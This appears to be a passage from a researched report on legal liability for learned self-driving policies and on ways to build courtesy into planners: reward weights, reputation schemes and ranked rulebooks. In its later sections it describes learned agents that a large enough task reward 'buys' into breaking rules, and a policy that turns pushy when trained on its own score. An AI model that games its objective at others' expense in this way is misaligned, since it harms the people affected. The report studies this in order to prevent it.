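The cyclist can also argue that the car was a defective product. American law distinguishes a manufacturing defect, where one item departs from its intended design, from a design defect, which every item shares. A learned habit usually looks like a design defect, because every taxi in the fleet runs the same policy. But if the maker's specification requires a full stop and the trained policy only slows down, the cyclist might argue that the car departs from its intended design and so has a manufacturing defect. That would help the cyclist a great deal, because a maker is liable for manufacturing defects however careful it was.

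For design defects, many states follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential 1998 summary of American law. The claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. This test is close to negligence because it depends on foreseeable risks and reasonable alternatives, although people often call it strict liability. Some states, including California, also let a claimant argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

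For a learned policy, an alternative design is unusually easy to imagine but hard to demonstrate. The same car trained on a different mix of clips would be an alternative design, but only the maker can train it, so an older version of the software may be the best substitute. A cyclist hurt by one of Waymo's newly assertive cars could point out that the company's earlier cars waited. Waymo would answer that those cars held up traffic, and the court would have to weigh the delay against the injuries, much as in the formula.

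The parties in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the best-known American case on automated driving, dispute how far a maker must go in adopting better designs. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

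According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury decided that Autopilot's design and rollout had helped enable the driver's inattention. In July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups asked the appeal court to throw out the verdict, objecting to any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". The case concerned an inattentive driver rather than social behaviour that a car had learned from data. But if the court accepts the groups' objection in broad terms, claimants may find it harder to argue that a maker should have used a more considerate policy than its competitors did.

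### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will soon make the cyclist's claim easier. It holds a maker liable for damage from a defective product, including software, whether or not the maker was at fault. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December). Older cars generally stay under the old rules. Retraining the policy might bring an older car under the new rules if the update counts as a "substantial modification", for example because it increases the risk in a way that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee.

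A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. The cyclist still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive helps her in two ways.

Once she has made her claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form. She could ask how often the policy takes one-second gaps, which clips the company kept, and what it tested before release.

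The court can also presume things in her favour, though the maker may rebut every presumption:

- If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes a defect.
- If the car broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court presumes a defect. Whether a traffic rule on leaving room for cyclists would count is open to argument.
- If an obvious malfunction caused the damage, the court presumes a defect. This probably wouldn't help her, since the car did what its training had taught it to do.
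- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite the disclosure, and she shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes it.

The last of these fits a learned trait best. But complexity alone isn't enough, because she still has to show that a defect is likely.

A maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This defence is the legal version of the responsibility-gap argument, but the directive makes it hard to use. The maker's own ignorance is no excuse if others knew enough to discover the defect. The relevant knowledge also includes anything learned while the maker still controls the product, and a maker that can update a car remotely keeps control long after the sale. A company that sells such a car in January and ignores research on learned driving habits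 published in June could not rely on what was known in January.

The directive covers only certain kinds of harm, including broken bones and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to the cyclist's bicycle, unless the cyclist is a courier who uses it only for work. A driver who had to brake hard, or a pedestrian whom the car ignored, has not suffered harm that the directive covers.

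### Late national laws

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith with less than four months to go, found that three states had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania). Twelve had prepared drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in the second week of October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria held a public consultation on a draft until 12 November but had no government bill before parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

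The delay matters because a directive does not bind private companies until a country has made it law. If the cyclist falls in Vienna before Austria has done so, she has to rely on the existing Austrian rules, which judges must read in line with the directive as far as they can. She could also sue the state for being late.

The national laws will also differ a little. Reed Smith note that Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden also propose softer wording than "excessive difficulties", which might make a presumption easier to obtain there than the directive was meant to allow.

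In some countries the cyclist may not need to sue the maker. In Germany the keeper of a motor vehicle has long been liable for injuries it causes, even when the keeper is not at fault, and the keeper's insurer pays. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker, so the learned policy is still disputed, but between two companies that can afford experts.

### What the cyclist would still have to prove

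A single cut-in looks like ordinary driving. The trait appears only in the rates, which are 30% for this policy and 12% for the alternative. The cyclist has seen one encounter, while the maker has recorded millions, so she can't show that the trait exists unless the maker discloses its records.

She then has to show that it made a difference, because the patient version might have taken the same gap. Assume that the assertive version takes every gap that the patient one takes, plus some others. The chance that the patient version would have waited is then

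1 − 12% / 30% = 60%

Civil courts usually require more than 50%, so she wins on this point. If the alternative took 18% of such gaps instead of 12%, the chance would be only 40% and she would lose. Every other cyclist the fleet injured this way would lose too, although four in ten would not have been hurt under the better policy. A claimant who relies on statistics alone can win on this point only if the policy's trait more than doubles the rate of the dangerous action.

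An expert can run the patient version on the sensor data logged in the accident and see whether it waits, which is better evidence than statistics and impossible to get for a human driver. If the policy samples its actions, the expert would have to run it many times and report a probability. But the patient version has to exist already, because the directive covers relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and that doesn't include a retraining run that nobody has carried out. Reed Smith expect that a company may have to compile or classify what it has, but training a new model for the other side at its own expense would be a much greater demand.

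Proving that the training data caused the trait is even harder, for the same reasons that it is hard to separate the effects of data and design on public roads. The cyclist often doesn't have to prove this. In a product liability claim, she has to show that the defect caused her injury, but not what caused the defect. If the car cuts in dangerously and a safer version was feasible, it matters little whether the behaviour came from a training clip, a reward or a line of code. The origin matters much more in negligence, where she has to identify what the company did carelessly, and when the companies behind the car dispute who should pay.

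### Data suppliers, model suppliers, makers and drivers

| Party | What it could be liable for | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Describing or labelling its recordings carelessly | The recordings are not in the car |
| Model supplier | A defective software component | The maker's own training may have caused the trait |
| Carmaker | The whole car, including components it built in | Showing that the behaviour is a defect |
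| Supervising driver | Failing to watch the road or step in | The cut-in may be over before anyone can react |

The European directive covers makers of components, including intangible ones. A pretrained vision-language model inside a planner would therefore seem to qualify, unless its developer released it as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity. A dataset is a more doubtful case, because it shapes the policy but isn't installed in the car. If it isn't a component, the supplier's duties come from its contract with the maker and perhaps from negligence law. The most useful duty would be to describe honestly who drove, where, and what the supplier filtered out. A supplier that gives a clear warning, as Waymo does about the mixture of manual and autonomous driving in its public dataset, passes much of the responsibility to a developer who ignores the warning.

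The cyclist's safest claim is against the carmaker. The carmaker is liable for defective components it built into the car, it can't exclude that liability by contract, and she can claim the full amount from it even if a supplier is also liable. The carmaker may then recover money from the supplier, but it can agree to waive that right if the supplier is a small software company. A model supplier can also defend itself by showing that the car's design or the carmaker's instructions caused the defect. That defence should succeed if the carmaker fine-tuned a neutral model on data from assertive drivers.

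When a person is supervising the car, makers tend to blame that person. Tesla argued in *Benavides* that McGee alone was at fault and that the car was not defective, according to CBT News. Stilgoe borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for a user in this position, who absorbs the blame for the technology's failure the way the crumple zone of a car absorbs a crash. McGee had been looking for his phone, so some of the blame was fairly his. A driver who is watching the road when the car cuts in on a cyclist within a second has done much less wrong. But a driver who has seen the car do this many times and keeps using it in heavy bicycle traffic has had some warning, and a court could take that into account.

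The two legal systems also divide liability differently. The Florida jury assigned each party a percentage of the responsibility. Under the European directive, the fault of a third party, such as the supervising driver, doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the victim. Only the victim's own fault can reduce it, for instance if they were riding without lights at night.

A company's knowledge still matters for punitive damages, which made up most of the award in *Benavides*. Florida reserves these damages for intentional misconduct and gross negligence. A company that measured its policy's behaviour, found the trait and released the car anyway is therefore more exposed to them than one that never measured it. That gives a cautious legal department a reason not to measure, which is close to what Stilgoe feared. The European rules on disclosure and discoverable defects encourage measurement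 instead, because under them a maker gains nothing from not knowing.

### Traffic offences without a driver

Most pushy driving injures nobody, so compensation law doesn't apply to it. Police can ticket human drivers for some of it, but for years police in California had nobody to ticket when a driverless car committed a moving violation. Officers in San Bruno faced this problem when they watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn. In September 2026, *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) still described driverless cars and human drivers as being in "two different legal realities".

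A 2024 California law, AB 1777, addresses the gap. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who observes an alleged traffic violation by an autonomous vehicle can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) memo *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the company has 72 hours to pass the notice on to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marked the driving as dangerous. The memo mentions no fine for the violation itself, but a company that fails to report may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked. According to the California Assembly Democratic Caucus (2024), the purpose is to give the DMV enough data to track safety and adjust permits.

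There seems to be no public count of the notices so far, but the DMV has used its power over permits. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymos had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions on Highway 101. The order covers only California, but the company then stopped using freeways in all its markets, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). Neither account mentions noncompliance notices, so the notices may have played no part in the ban.

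A company can treat a small fine as a fee, whereas losing a permit stops its service. San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, totalling $957,008, or about $115 each, according to city figures in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). The monthly rate rose from roughly 350 in 2025 to over 600 in 2026. The fleet may have grown too, but there is no sign that the fines changed how the cars park.

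Notices suit learned traits in one respect, because a hundred notices to one fleet are all evidence about one policy, whereas a hundred human drivers who fail to give way are separate cases. The DMV could compare the number of notices with the miles driven and see whether a software update made things worse. But an officer needs an alleged violation to issue a notice, so a car that always takes the small gap where the law allows it would never receive one for doing so.

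The UK has gone further in deciding beforehand who is responsible. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every authorised self-driving vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the maker or the software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle commits traffic infractions, the authorities can fine the entity, order it to make changes or put things right for those affected, or withdraw the authorisation. The person in the driver's seat, the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but must take over when the system issues a proper request and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. For vehicles without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator has its own duties. The government has aimed to have the whole scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

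Under an earlier British Act, from 2018, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person first and can then claim against whoever was responsible. Together, the two Acts would almost close the responsibility gap in the cyclist's case. She would deal with an insurer, and the authorities would deal with the entity, without anyone having to find a person who meant the car to cut in. However, the sanctions for infractions, like a Californian notice, depend on a breach of traffic law.

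### When unequal treatment is the harm

A policy that stops less often for some pedestrians can wrong them without injuring anyone or breaking a traffic rule. Discrimination law looks promising here because part of it doesn't require intent. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, applying the same practice to everybody is indirect discrimination if the practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and isn't a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. A driving policy that nobody designed to be biased could meet that definition.

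The obstacle is that the Act covers only certain relationships, such as those with employers, landlords and service providers. A robotaxi company provides a service to its passengers, so the Act could apply if its cars avoided picking people up in certain neighbourhoods. But a pedestrian waiting at the kerb for the car to stop isn't a customer and hasn't asked for a service. The Act also protects only listed characteristics, which include age, disability, race and sex but not homelessness, so it wouldn't cover the widest gap in the Austin study.

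Public authorities have a broader duty, and relying on it may be the better route. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled in *Bridges* that South Wales Police had breached their equality duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not require proof that it was biased. A public body that authorises or buys automated vehicles without asking whether they yield less often to some groups of people might be open to the same criticism.

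American law helps the pedestrian less. Courts have accepted claims based on effect alone mainly in employment and housing, and in April 2025 a presidential order told federal agencies to give such claims low priority. In employment cases, however, a software supplier can be a defendant. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants sue a company that supplies screening software to employers, and in May 2025 it allowed a claim about the software's effect on older applicants to go ahead as a group action.

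### Liability and the training method

In agency theory, economists have for decades studied the similar problem of how a principal, such as an employer, can get good work from an agent it can't watch all day. The employer can pay by results or monitor what the agent does. Di and colleagues match the ways of training a car to these two options. Reinforcement learning with a reward only at the end is outcome-based, like paying by results, while behavioural cloning is behaviour-based, like monitoring. Reinforcement learning with a reward at every step falls in between.

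They recommend outcome-based training for tasks where the right behaviour is hard to specify but the result is easy to measure, and they include merging among these tasks. This is reasonable for collisions. It works less well for courtesy, because the burden on the driver behind is part of the result and developers seldom measure it.

Di and colleagues acknowledge a limit to the analogy. An employee has their own preferences, whereas a car's designer chooses its reward. The conflict of interest is therefore more between the company and other road users than between the designer and the car, and tort law addresses conflicts of that kind. Di and colleagues suggest adding a "liability cost" to the reward in reinforcement learning, so that a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre lowers the policy's total reward. They warn that this is only a soft constraint, because a large enough reward for progress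 can outweigh it. A cloned policy has no reward to adjust, so they advise training it only on safe demonstrations.

They don't propose a separate tort rule for each training method, but the method matters for negligence. For a policy trained on a reward, a court would examine the reward formula and ask whether a careful company would have set such a low penalty for injuries. For a cloned policy, it would have to examine how the company chose, graded and filtered thousands or millions of clips, which is slower and easier to get wrong. Companies usually combine the two methods, so a court may have to do both. Under strict liability it would not have to do either, because the company pays for the injuries however it trained the car. That is a good argument for strict liability for learned policies.

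Strict liability could also delay cars that are safer than human drivers. In models that Di and colleagues review, the liability regime affects how much makers invest in safety, when they launch and how many people buy automated cars. Under one proposal in their review, manufacturer residual liability, the maker would pay whenever the victim and the operator had both taken due care. In the cyclist's case, the company would bear the loss without any inquiry into what it intended or foresaw.

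Even perfect liability rules would not make a car drive courteously. In the merge example, going first was worth 10 to the ramp car and 4 to the other driver, while yielding was worth 7 and 9. Suppose going first carries an expected collision cost of 1, which now includes everything the maker would have to pay to anyone who was hurt. A policy that counts only the ramp car's side still goes first, for 9 against 7, although yielding is better for the two drivers combined, by 16 to 13. The difference comes from the delay and hard braking imposed on the other driver, who has no claim for either.

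## How can social orientation be made an explicit setting?

The driver who has to brake for a merging car has no legal claim for the braking or the delay, but a developer can still make the car count both. One way is to add a courtesy term to the objective of the planner, the software that chooses the car's path. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, proposed a planner that pays for the inconvenience it causes. For each candidate plan, it predicts how the other driver would respond and what that would cost the driver in speed, comfort and safety. It compares this cost with a baseline, which is what the driver would otherwise have faced:

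total cost = own cost + courtesy weight × max(0, other driver's cost − baseline cost)

The planner picks the plan with the lowest objective value, carries out its first tenth of a second, and then plans again. The "max" penalises the car for leaving someone worse off than the baseline but gives it no reward for leaving them better off.

In the earlier merge, suppose the baseline is an undisturbed drive, worth 9 to the driver in the lane. That driver loses 5 if the ramp car goes first, and the ramp car loses 3 if it yields. The ramp car therefore yields when its courtesy weight is above 0.6. A weight of 0.6 gives the other driver's loss the same relative weight as an SVO angle of about 31 degrees.

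The result depends heavily on the baseline, and Sun and colleagues tried three:

- The automated car isn't there at all.
- The automated car does whatever would help the other driver most.
- The automated car carries on as it was.

Suppose the ramp car was already speeding towards the gap, so the other driver would have had to brake anyway. Under the third baseline, going first then adds no inconvenience, so the car goes first however high its courtesy weight. Similarly, in a simulated junction where a person wanted to make a right turn in front of the automated car, the car let the person go first under the first two baselines but not under the third.

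Sun and colleagues examined whether people drive as if they had a courtesy term. They fitted their model to 100 recorded lane changes on a Californian motorway, with and without the term, and tested both versions on 53 others. The version with the term came closer to what the drivers had done and left more room for the driver behind.

Courtesy doesn't have to slow traffic down. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) defined courtesy as changing the other driver's plans as little as possible, and simulated cars entering an American roundabout. A car designed only for courtesy kept an average of 10.26 metres from the other car, and each encounter took 4.38 seconds, compared with 8.74 metres and 4.63 seconds for a selfish car. The courteous car braked if it was behind and sped up to get out of the way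 if it was ahead. However, the simulation gave the other car exact information about what the first car would do next, so neither lost time to hesitation.

The main weakness of a courtesy term is that its weight is difficult to set, as Sun and colleagues note. They point out that learning the weight from recordings would give the car the recorded drivers' level of courtesy, which may not be what we want. Their car was also courteous to only one person. In one simulation, with a high enough weight, it backed up to block a third car so that the favoured driver could get past.

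### An angle in the reward

A developer can also put the SVO angle itself into the objective. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) combines the two approaches by weighting the car's own cost with the cosine of the angle and a courtesy term with the sine. In reinforcement learning, the angle goes into the reward, as in Poots's merging policies. He tested three of them on 100 simulated merges each:

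| Angle | Collisions | Merges with hard braking | Merges badly placed in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 9 | 19 |
| 45° | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 90° | 0 | 7 | 36 |

Some of the differences in hard braking are small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in placement are too large for that. The policy at 90 degrees gave no weight to its own ride, so it often merged too close to the car in front, and it had to brake itself in four of its seven cases of hard braking. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) likewise finds that the best angle for traffic as a whole is between the two extremes.

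Poots had to train a new policy for every angle. In *Learn2Drive*, Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025) made the angle an input to the network, alongside the gap ahead, the relative speed and the car's own speed, so one network can run at several settings. They simulated five cars in stop-and-go traffic. The first car replayed a recorded drive, the second was automated, and the other three followed a standard model of human driving. The effort column below is an index of how much the automated car accelerates and brakes, and the speeds are relative to the 0-degree setting.

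| Angle | Effort of the automated car | Its average speed | Speed of the car behind it | Speed of the last car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.02 | – | – | – |
| 45° | 0.45 | +68% | +51% | +35% |
| 90° | 0.55 | +72% | +55% | +38% |

Nearly all of the benefit appears by 45 degrees. But the comparison makes the prosocial settings look better than it should, because the only selfish goal in the formula is to avoid accelerating. At 0 degrees the car drove at only 1 to 2 metres per second, which few passengers would consider selfish, and the car itself gained more speed from the prosocial settings than any car behind it did. A selfish setting that rewarded saving passengers' time would be a harder test. The training also penalised the network if its effort did not rise with the angle or if the followers did not benefit, so these penalties partly account for the trend in the table.

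A deeper problem is that angles have no fixed unit. To make the two goals comparable, Liu and colleagues divide each by its average size in the training data. Suppose a developer retrains the network on more congested roads, where the following cars deviate twice as much from their desired speed. The formula squares these deviations, so the average it divides by quadruples. The same deviation then counts a quarter as much, and a setting of 45 degrees has the effect that about 14 degrees had before. The car could therefore become noticeably less considerate even though the setting shown on the dashboard had not changed.

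### A style label

A policy that learns by imitation may have no reward in which to set an angle, but the developer can label the demonstrations instead. In the two-city example, a policy that couldn't tell the cities apart learned a blend of their yield rates. If every clip is labelled with its driving style and the policy receives that label as an input, it can learn to yield 80% of the time under one label and 30% under the other. The mix of clips then no longer matters, at least if there are enough of each style. Whoever sets the label when the car drives chooses which yield rate it uses.

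*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to individual drivers. Thirty people drove twenty scenarios in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and filled in a questionnaire about their background and habits. One network turned each person's written profile into a list of numbers, and another did the same for stretches of that person's driving. Training made the two lists similar if they came from the same person and different if they didn't. The driving policy first learned by imitation, then received the profile's numbers as an input while reinforcement learning rewarded it for driving like that person.

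The team reports results for four drivers, two of whom the policy had not been trained on. On each driver's test routes, it checked whether the policy's driving fell into the same group as the driver's. The groups matched 92% of the time for the two familiar drivers and 83% for the two new ones. With three routes for each of four kinds of scenario, that is 11 and 10 routes out of 12. The policy seems to capture something about a person's style, but the sample is very small.

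A passenger can also give an instruction such as "I'm late for work". For each instruction and scenario, a language model proposes how much the reward should weigh safety, efficiency and comfort, and experts review the proposal. Wang and colleagues compared this with a version whose three weights never change:

| Reward weights | Instruction | Average speed | Travel time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
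| Fixed | Aggressive | 7.86 m/s | 19.7 s | 71.0% |
| Fixed | Conservative | 7.75 m/s | 22.5 s | 71.1% |
| Set by style | Aggressive | 7.72 m/s | 26.9 s | 67.4% |
| Set by style | Conservative | 6.18 m/s | 47.4 s | 71.6% |

With fixed reward weights, the instruction barely changed how the car drove, so understanding the words was not enough. When the weights depended on driving style, the two instructions produced clearly different driving, but aggressive driving succeeded less often, which may be because the reward allows a shorter time to collision for that style. A passenger who asks the car to hurry therefore also chooses a smaller safety margin, and other people share the risk.

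A style label is a rather imprecise way to set social orientation. The reward in *Drive My Way* covers safety and the car's own pace and comfort, but not the delay the car causes others. "Conservative" therefore means slow and careful, which the driver behind may not find considerate. Labels describing how a driver treats other people would fit better, but someone would have to watch the clips and write them. All of the driving in the study took place in a simulator.

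### Written rules and learned manners

Labels and weights both leave open what happens when courteous driving and the law conflict. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) separates the two, using written rules for safety and law and a model, learned from data, of which speeds are socially normal. If the policy chooses an action that the written rules forbid, the system carries out the nearest permitted action instead. The policy may depart from the learned norms, but doing so lowers its "reputation", a number from 0 to 1.

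At each step, the system measures how far the chosen action is from what the rules permit and from what the norms accept, and takes the larger of the two distances:

compliance = max(0, 1 − distance / tolerance)

new reputation = the smaller of compliance and (r + α(eʳ − 1) + 0.001)

Here r is the old reputation, and α sets how quickly reputation recovers. Reputation can fall sharply in a single step but recovers slowly. The system then multiplies any positive reward by the reputation and makes any penalty up to twice as large. A policy that has just been rude therefore receives almost no reward for making progress until it has behaved well for a while.

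In a simulated junction, the policy had to cross as fast as it could without exceeding 50 km/h or ignoring a car that had priority. The tolerance was 1 km/h, and with α at 0.1 a ruined reputation took 45 steps, or about 4.5 seconds, to recover. Varys and colleagues compared the full system with two cut-down versions:

| Version | Time to cross | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated human drivers | 21.7–22.5 s | Stopped for the car with priority, sometimes sped |
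| Rules and learned norms | about 22.5 s | Stopped and waited, like the human drivers |
| Rules only | about 15 s | Accelerated abruptly to avoid having to wait |
| Learned norms only | about 16 s | Sped, then crossed without stopping |

The version with only rules was unsocial because the rules covered collisions, priority and the speed limit, but not how hard a car may accelerate. It found the fastest legal crossing, which was aggressive. The version with only learned norms sped because some of the drivers in its data did, so the learned range of normal speeds extended above the limit. It also ignored another car's priority at the junction, because this counted only as another departure from normal speed, and the benefit of crossing quickly outweighed the temporary loss of reputation.

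The full system's match with human driving is limited evidence, because the "human" drivers were simulated. They followed the same driving model that supplied the safety rules, but with varied top speeds and accelerations. The match also depended on α. When reputation recovered in 15 steps instead of 45, the policy crossed in about 20 seconds, faster than any of the simulated drivers.

According to Varys and colleagues, a more basic weakness is that the system can't distinguish antisocial from social driving if both are legal and occur in the data. If one driver in twenty cuts in, cutting in is within the learned range and doesn't lower reputation. What counts as normal still depends on the makeup of the dataset, although the data can no longer override the law. They suggest that accounting for how often people behave in each way could help.

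### Ranked rules

A developer can extend the split between law and manners into a complete ranking of rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, called such a ranking a rulebook and used it on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule measures how badly a plan violates it, and a rule can also be a preference, such as comfort or punctuality. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

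A rulebook for the merge could look like this, with invented violation scores:

| Rule, from highest to lowest | Going first | Yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Don't collide | 0 | 0 |
| Obey traffic law | 0 | 0 |
| Don't make others brake harder than 2 m/s² | 1 | 0 |
| Don't lose time | 0 | 3 |

The car yields, because yielding does worse only on lost time and does better on a higher-ranked rule. If the developer swaps the last two rules, the car goes first and is exactly as safe and legal as before. Anyone who can read the list can see whether the car is set to yield or go first here, which isn't true of a network's parameters or even of an angle whose payoffs are hidden in code.

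Under a strict ranking, no gain on a lower rule can make up for a loss on a higher one, which is both the purpose of the ranking and its main drawback. With the rules in the order shown, the car would wait ten minutes on the ramp to spare one driver from braking at 2.1 m/s². Rulebooks allow for this by letting rules share a rank. According to *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), an ordinary weighted sum is the special case where all rules are equally important. A developer could therefore rank safety and law strictly, then put courtesy and lost time together on a lower rank and weigh them with an SVO angle. Two rules, such as protecting property and protecting animals, can also be incomparable, in which case the rulebook doesn't determine which of two plans is better.

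Uncertainty causes a similar problem, because no plan can be guaranteed to avoid a collision. If any reduction in collision risk, however small, outranked all lower-priority rules, the car might stay parked. A practical rulebook therefore has to ignore risks below some threshold, and somebody has to choose that threshold. Newer work, such as *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), extends the method to uncertain outcomes.

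The right order of rules can also change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for rulebooks, sorts its rules into groups such as safety-critical rules, road compliance, precautions and passenger comfort, so that a developer can reorder whole groups instead of every pair of rules. It presents its own orderings only as reference points, because different driving contexts need different priorities. The car then has to recognise which context it is in, and a mistake could bring back unintended social behaviour.

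There is little numerical evidence about what ranking adds. Hajieghrary and colleagues tested a planner that follows ranked rules, and it nearly matched recorded driving on rules about safety and traffic law. This shows that a car with ranked rules can drive competently in simulation, but not that it drives better than one that weighs the same rules against each other.

### Can a large enough reward buy a violation?

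The main argument for ranking objectives is an objection to weighted sums. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study an agent that has to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. They say the agent can be "bought" if it adds the values of the two with fixed weights and gives the task any weight at all, because a sufficiently valuable task then makes it almost certain to break the rule.

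They illustrate this with an invented environment of 144 situations, which differ in the value of the task (T) and the seriousness of the rule (C). When C is 2 or more, people never approve of breaking the rule. With the weights that fit this environment best, the agent breaks the rule with probability

1 / (1 + e^(2.98C − 2.18T))

For a serious rule with C at 2.5, that is 0.5% when the task is worth 1, 29% when it is worth 3, and 97% when it is worth 5. It reaches 50% when the task is worth about 3.4. The designer could give the task no weight, but then the agent would never choose it more than half the time, even where people nearly always want it done. The same two weights apply everywhere, so the agent can't take the task's value into account in one situation and ignore it in another.

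Courtesy terms, SVO angles and style weights are all used in sums of this kind. At an SVO angle of 40 degrees, the 5 points of harm that going first would cause count the same as a loss of about 4.2 points to the ramp car in the merge. The car therefore yields if going first would gain it 3 points, and goes first if the gain is 5.

Letting an urgent task outweigh courtesy is no great fault. A considerate driver who is rushing someone to hospital also pushes in, and most people would want the car to do the same. Brennan and colleagues similarly distinguish trade-offs, where people sometimes approve of putting the task first, from constraints, where they never do. Their objection is a reason to leave running a red light out of the sum, but not merging.

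A large enough weight on the rule solves the problem as long as the possible penalty for delay is limited. Suppose that a trip can be delayed by at most 600 seconds, and that the planner measures other people's braking in steps of 0.1 m/s². If the planner penalises each extra m/s² more heavily than 6,000 seconds of delay, no delay can outweigh a single step, and the weighted sum makes the same choices as a ranking. The guarantee fails if something raises the penalty for delay beyond what the engineer allowed for. An instruction like "I'm late for work" could do that if it raises the weight on speed, which is roughly how the aggressive style works in *Drive My Way*.

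*HAVA* answers the objection by removing forbidden actions, so even a large reward cannot make the agent take them. A large enough reward can, however, outweigh its learned norms. In a small grid world, Varys and colleagues let an agent take a short cut across a lawn, against the social norm. When reputation recovered in four steps, the short cut was worth 86 points and walking round the lawn 67, so the agent would have crossed it. Walking round became the best option only when recovery took nine steps or more. The designer can discourage rudeness by slowing this recovery, but a big enough reward that arrives after the reputation has recovered can still make breaking the norm the better option.

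Ranked rules address the objection because, when plans are compared, no amount of saved time makes up for a worse violation of a higher-ranked rule. Rules that share a rank can still be traded against each other.

Both methods remove the ability to discover that a rule was wrong. An experienced driver may cross a solid line to get around a car waiting to turn left. A self-driving car that may never cross a solid line stays behind the waiting car, and so does one that ranks traffic law above lost time. Brennan and colleagues quantify this kind of mistake with a model in which people discard every copy of an agent that takes an action they didn't want. If the agent may never do something that people want in 5% of cases, all of its copies fail together, after 20 encounters on average. Real cars would only get stuck, but a whole fleet would get stuck in the same places.

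Their alternative is an agent that learns, for each kind of situation, how often people approve of putting the task first, and then puts the task first equally often. The value of the task doesn't enter the calculation, so raising it doesn't make a violation more likely. After 139 cases in which people never approved, such an agent would break the rule with a probability of about 0.7%, but that probability never reaches zero. An agent with no initial leaning either way would be expected to break the rule four or five times over those 139 cases. Later training that rewards only the task can also undo this learning, and takes about as many cases to do so. Something similar happened in the crossing game, where a policy that had learned from people became pushy once it was trained on its own score.

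Brennan and colleagues therefore recommend building in the rules that designers are sure of and leaving the rest to learning. For a car, the built-in rules would cover collisions and red lights, while the size of gap to leave a stranger at a merge would be learned. Rules that careful drivers sometimes break, such as not crossing solid lines, are harder to place. The results come from mathematics and from small neural networks with two objectives, so they show what fixed weights can do in principle, but not how often a driving policy would break a rule to do better on another objective.

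### Taking advantage of a courteous car

An explicit setting is easier to inspect, but it also makes the car easier to exploit. Suppose that the driver in the lane can close the gap as the ramp car approaches. If the ramp car yields, the driver gets 9 as before. If it doesn't, there is a near-collision, worth −20 to the driver. Leaving the gap open lets the ramp car in and is worth 4. If the car yields with probability q, closing the gap pays when

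9q − 20(1 − q) > 4

which is true for any q above about 83%. Against a car that yields 80% of the time, a self-interested driver is better off leaving the gap open, and against one that yields 90% of the time, the same driver is better off closing it. So a small increase in courtesy can change how other people behave. A driver who meets a stranger has to guess q, but anybody who shares the road with a recognisable fleet can learn it.

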